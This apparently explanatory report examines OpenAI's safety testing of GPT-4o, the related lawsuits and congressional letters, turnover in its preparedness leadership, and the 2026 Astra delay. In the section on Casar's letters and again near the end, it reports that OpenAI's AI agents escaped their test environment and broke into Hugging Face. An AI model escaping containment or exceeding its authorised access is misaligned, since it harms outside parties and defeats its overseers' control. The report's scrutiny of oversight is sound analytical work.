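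The testing could matter more in the state cases. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. If OpenAI told the public its product was safe while knowing it had rushed the tests, that would help show deception, even if longer tests would not have prevented any particular harm.

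In early 2026 a San Francisco judge brought many of the private cases together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that there were 13, including the Raines', and that one plaintiffs' lawyer had objected. In August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

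*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. The states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, citing insufficient testing between releases and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. With Florida's case, nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week.

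No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI rushed the GPT-4o tests. The coordinated cases may still produce better evidence than Congress obtained, because plaintiffs can use discovery to require OpenAI to hand over relevant documents. Dated test results, or messages between Murati and the safety staff, would settle much of what the anonymous accounts leave uncertain.

### Representative Casar's letters of 2026

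In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for cybersecurity had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Greg Casar and 28 colleagues wrote to Altman on 10 August. Most of their 23 questions were about the break-in, but in question 11, as published by Casar's office (2026), they asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, "at what capability level, on what date, and by whom". They also asked whether the safeguards for that level were in place before the test began.

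Casar and his colleagues asked a better question than the ones Congress asked in 2024 when they requested a rating, a date and a name. Schatz and his colleagues had asked about general practice, and Warren and Trahan had asked for a chart of the process, which OpenAI could have drawn without disclosing what had happened to any particular model. For GPT-4o, the public has the rating and a scorecard that OpenAI dated 8 May 2024, but not the name of the person who approved the release.

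Question 22 concerned a weakness in the ratings. According to the letter, OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy. That month it released a model it rated high risk for cybersecurity, without certain safeguards the framework prescribed, on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If that is accurate, OpenAI justified omitting the safeguards with a judgment it admitted it couldn't test well.

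OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and listed the models' classification among the questions it left unanswered. He gave the company until 15 September to say who had rated the models and when.

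## Who led preparedness at OpenAI, in 2024 and since

OpenAI hasn't said publicly who approved GPT-4o. In May 2024, Aleksander Madry was head of preparedness, Mira Murati was chief technology officer and Sam Altman was chief executive. Formally, the decision to approve the model belonged to Altman or someone he designated.

### Who could move the launch date

In the published accounts, the Preparedness team planned around the launch date and never changed it. Murati had delayed other launches, but she reportedly refused the safety teams' plea for more time on GPT-4o. No account suggests that the head of preparedness also had the power to move a launch date.

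It is unclear whether Madry himself asked for a delay. The Post didn't name the Preparedness representative it quoted, and the plea to Murati came from "the safety teams" in general.

The head of preparedness had indirect power to stop a model. His team produced the evidence for the risk ratings, so an alarming finding could stop a model if the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accepted it. He apparently couldn't delay a launch just because his team needed more time to test.

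The same facts can be read more favorably to OpenAI. Its leaders had agreed to keep an older version in reserve, which gave the team some influence over which version launched, if not over when. If the team had the executives' full support and enough time, as the representative said, Madry had little reason to fight over the date.

### Madry's reassignment in July 2024

OpenAI moved Madry to a job focused on AI reasoning less than a week before the senators' letter of 22 July, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. That puts the move between about 16 and 21 July, four to nine days after the Post's article. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story on 23 July.

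Altman wrote on X that Madry was working on a very important new research project. He added that two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over the Preparedness team "as part of unifying our safety work", Kaur and Biswas of Reuters reported. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Madry would have a bigger role in the research organization, and the company told CNBC that he would still do core safety work.

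An earlier Reuters report by Kaur, citing The Information, said that researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work. She seems to have been there from the start, since a 2023 recruiting notice, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, praised an early member named Tejal. The change in leadership therefore may not have disrupted the testing much.

None of these reports offers evidence that OpenAI removed Madry because of the article or the tests, though the timing might suggest it. The senators' letter is an even less likely cause, because OpenAI moved him before they sent it. Reasoning was also central to OpenAI's plans. Two months after the move, the company released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which fits the claim that Madry's new job was important.

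Because of the move, the person who had been responsible for the GPT-4o tests no longer ran the team by the time Congress began asking questions. Other people had to keep the team's resolution never to repeat such a week of testing.

### Who has led the team since

| Period | Who led the preparedness work | How the arrangement ended |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | He moved to research on reasoning |
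| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | He became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | Apparently no head of preparedness | OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to studying AI that improves itself |
| Since about August 2026 | Separate leaders for each risk, under Saachi Jain, head of safety | |

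Nobody has held the preparedness post for a full year, and the executives above it also changed. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and Weng left in November, so Altman was the only one of the three leaders from May still in the same job at the end of that year.

Candela disclosed on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had left the post three weeks earlier, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI didn't announce his departure. A spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework. By then Sandhini Agarwal was leading the Safety Advisory Group.

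The job then seems to have been vacant for about ten months, during which OpenAI launched GPT-5. In *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (2025), Rogelberg reported that Altman had warned applicants to expect a stressful job. On 3 February 2026, Altman announced that he had hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, a competitor, according to VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quoted him as saying of the task, "There's a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it!"

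The vacancy is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because someone senior was still responsible for the preparedness tests. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke succeeded Weng as head of safety systems in 2024 and that his work covered those tests. But he had many other duties, and for those ten months OpenAI apparently had no executive whose main job was catastrophic risk.

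Heidecke's departure became public in July 2026. Stan reported that OpenAI's safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and that Jain would run safety systems temporarily. Because Glaese oversees both research and safety, she may hear about problems earlier than an outsider would, but she also has to weigh any delay against her research teams' goals.

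A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), Constantin published the company's reply, which said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Scandinaro would next study the effects of self-improving AI, according to *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times article by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

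Both sides accept that OpenAI has divided the preparedness work by subject among senior staff, but they disagree about whether what remains is still a team. For a launch decision, that matters less than whether anyone sees all the results together and can argue for more time. Jain could do that, but only as one of many duties. It is unclear whether anyone still has the title of head of preparedness.

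### The board's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, two weeks after the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI also set up a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, to oversee launches. Its members included Altman, so he was helping to oversee launch decisions that he was responsible for.

On 16 September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, without Altman and chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The company said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. This most directly remedies what the critics had described that spring, because it gives people outside management explicit power to delay releases.

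The remedy depends, though, on what OpenAI's leaders tell the committee when they brief it on the test results. If the committee had existed in this form in May 2024, its members might have seen a scorecard five days before the launch that rated GPT-4o as medium risk, which would have given them no reason to step in. To use their power well, they would also have needed to know that some testers wanted more time.

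Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI's claim that it tested GPT-4o properly is still largely unproven.

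### Did OpenAI allow more time?

In July 2024, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had committed to giving its testers more time in future. But staff complained to Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI had released o1 prematurely that September. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from months.

OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and Heidecke said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, because a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. It saves less time on checking the answers, and for GPT-4o that checking had exposed the automatic grader's mistakes. Those mistakes made the model look more dangerous than it was, but a grader could also make a model look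 safer than it is.

The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, as the Post had, and OpenAI accepted in its reply that testing now took less time. OpenAI could still say that it gave testers as much time as they needed, but it had promised more time, and on this evidence the later models got no more than GPT-4o did.

OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework in the same month. Several of its changes bear on the GPT-4o dispute:

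- **Who decides.** The chief executive or a designated person still makes the final decision on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The framework assigns oversight to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
- **Ratings.** OpenAI dropped the low and medium ratings. It may now release a model with high capability if it judges the safeguards sufficient, whereas the old rule required a rating of medium or below after mitigation.
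- **Persuasion.** OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its other policies.
- **Testing.** The framework distinguishes automated tests, which OpenAI can run often, from slower expert investigations. It sets no minimum time for either.

The change on persuasion would have mattered most for GPT-4o. A researcher reportedly found a higher persuasion risk after the launch. Even if that finding was correct, the risk could not have blocked the release under the 2025 rules.

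OpenAI also wrote that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI is looking for a new Head of Preparedness* noted. The company said it would announce any such change publicly. The clause concerns safeguards rather than the length of testing, but it allows OpenAI to relax its own rules in response to a rival's conduct.

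### The Astra delay of 2026

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor comes from August 2026, when it held back a model called Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, at which a model can discover unknown software flaws and develop attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Altman wrote that "we need a little longer to do this safely", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

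OpenAI confirmed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had preliminary evidence of critical capability. The company also paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest training run on hold, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It made closer monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing power, compulsory for its most capable training runs, and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework again.

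After more tests, OpenAI rated Astra critical on 1 September, the first of its models to reach that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). The company planned a broad release but would let only a small group of testers use the strongest cybersecurity features (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The model had been released by 4 September (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

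OpenAI's final rating came 25 days after its first warning, more than three times the length of the week of tests on GPT-4o. Altman's statement leaves little doubt that Astra's release was delayed, but the length of the delay is uncertain because it's unclear when the company had meant to release it.

The comparison with 2024 is imperfect because OpenAI had an alarming test result for Astra and was under public scrutiny after its agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. It had no such result when the safety teams reportedly asked Murati for more time in 2024. The Astra delay shows that OpenAI will postpone a launch when its tests find something serious, but it is weaker evidence that the company would do so just because testers hadn't finished.

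The break-in also shows why those testers might need the time. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Staff had also expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, and in that case they seem to have been broadly right.

A month after Astra's release, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. He argued that the company rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quoted his view that the company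 "has thrived by trial and error".

Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than most because he gave his name and had seen many launches from the inside. He had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, including when it launched GPT-4o, though his complaint is about the company's culture, not that week in particular. If he is right, the hurry of May 2024 was still normal at OpenAI more than two years later, and the Astra delay was an exception.
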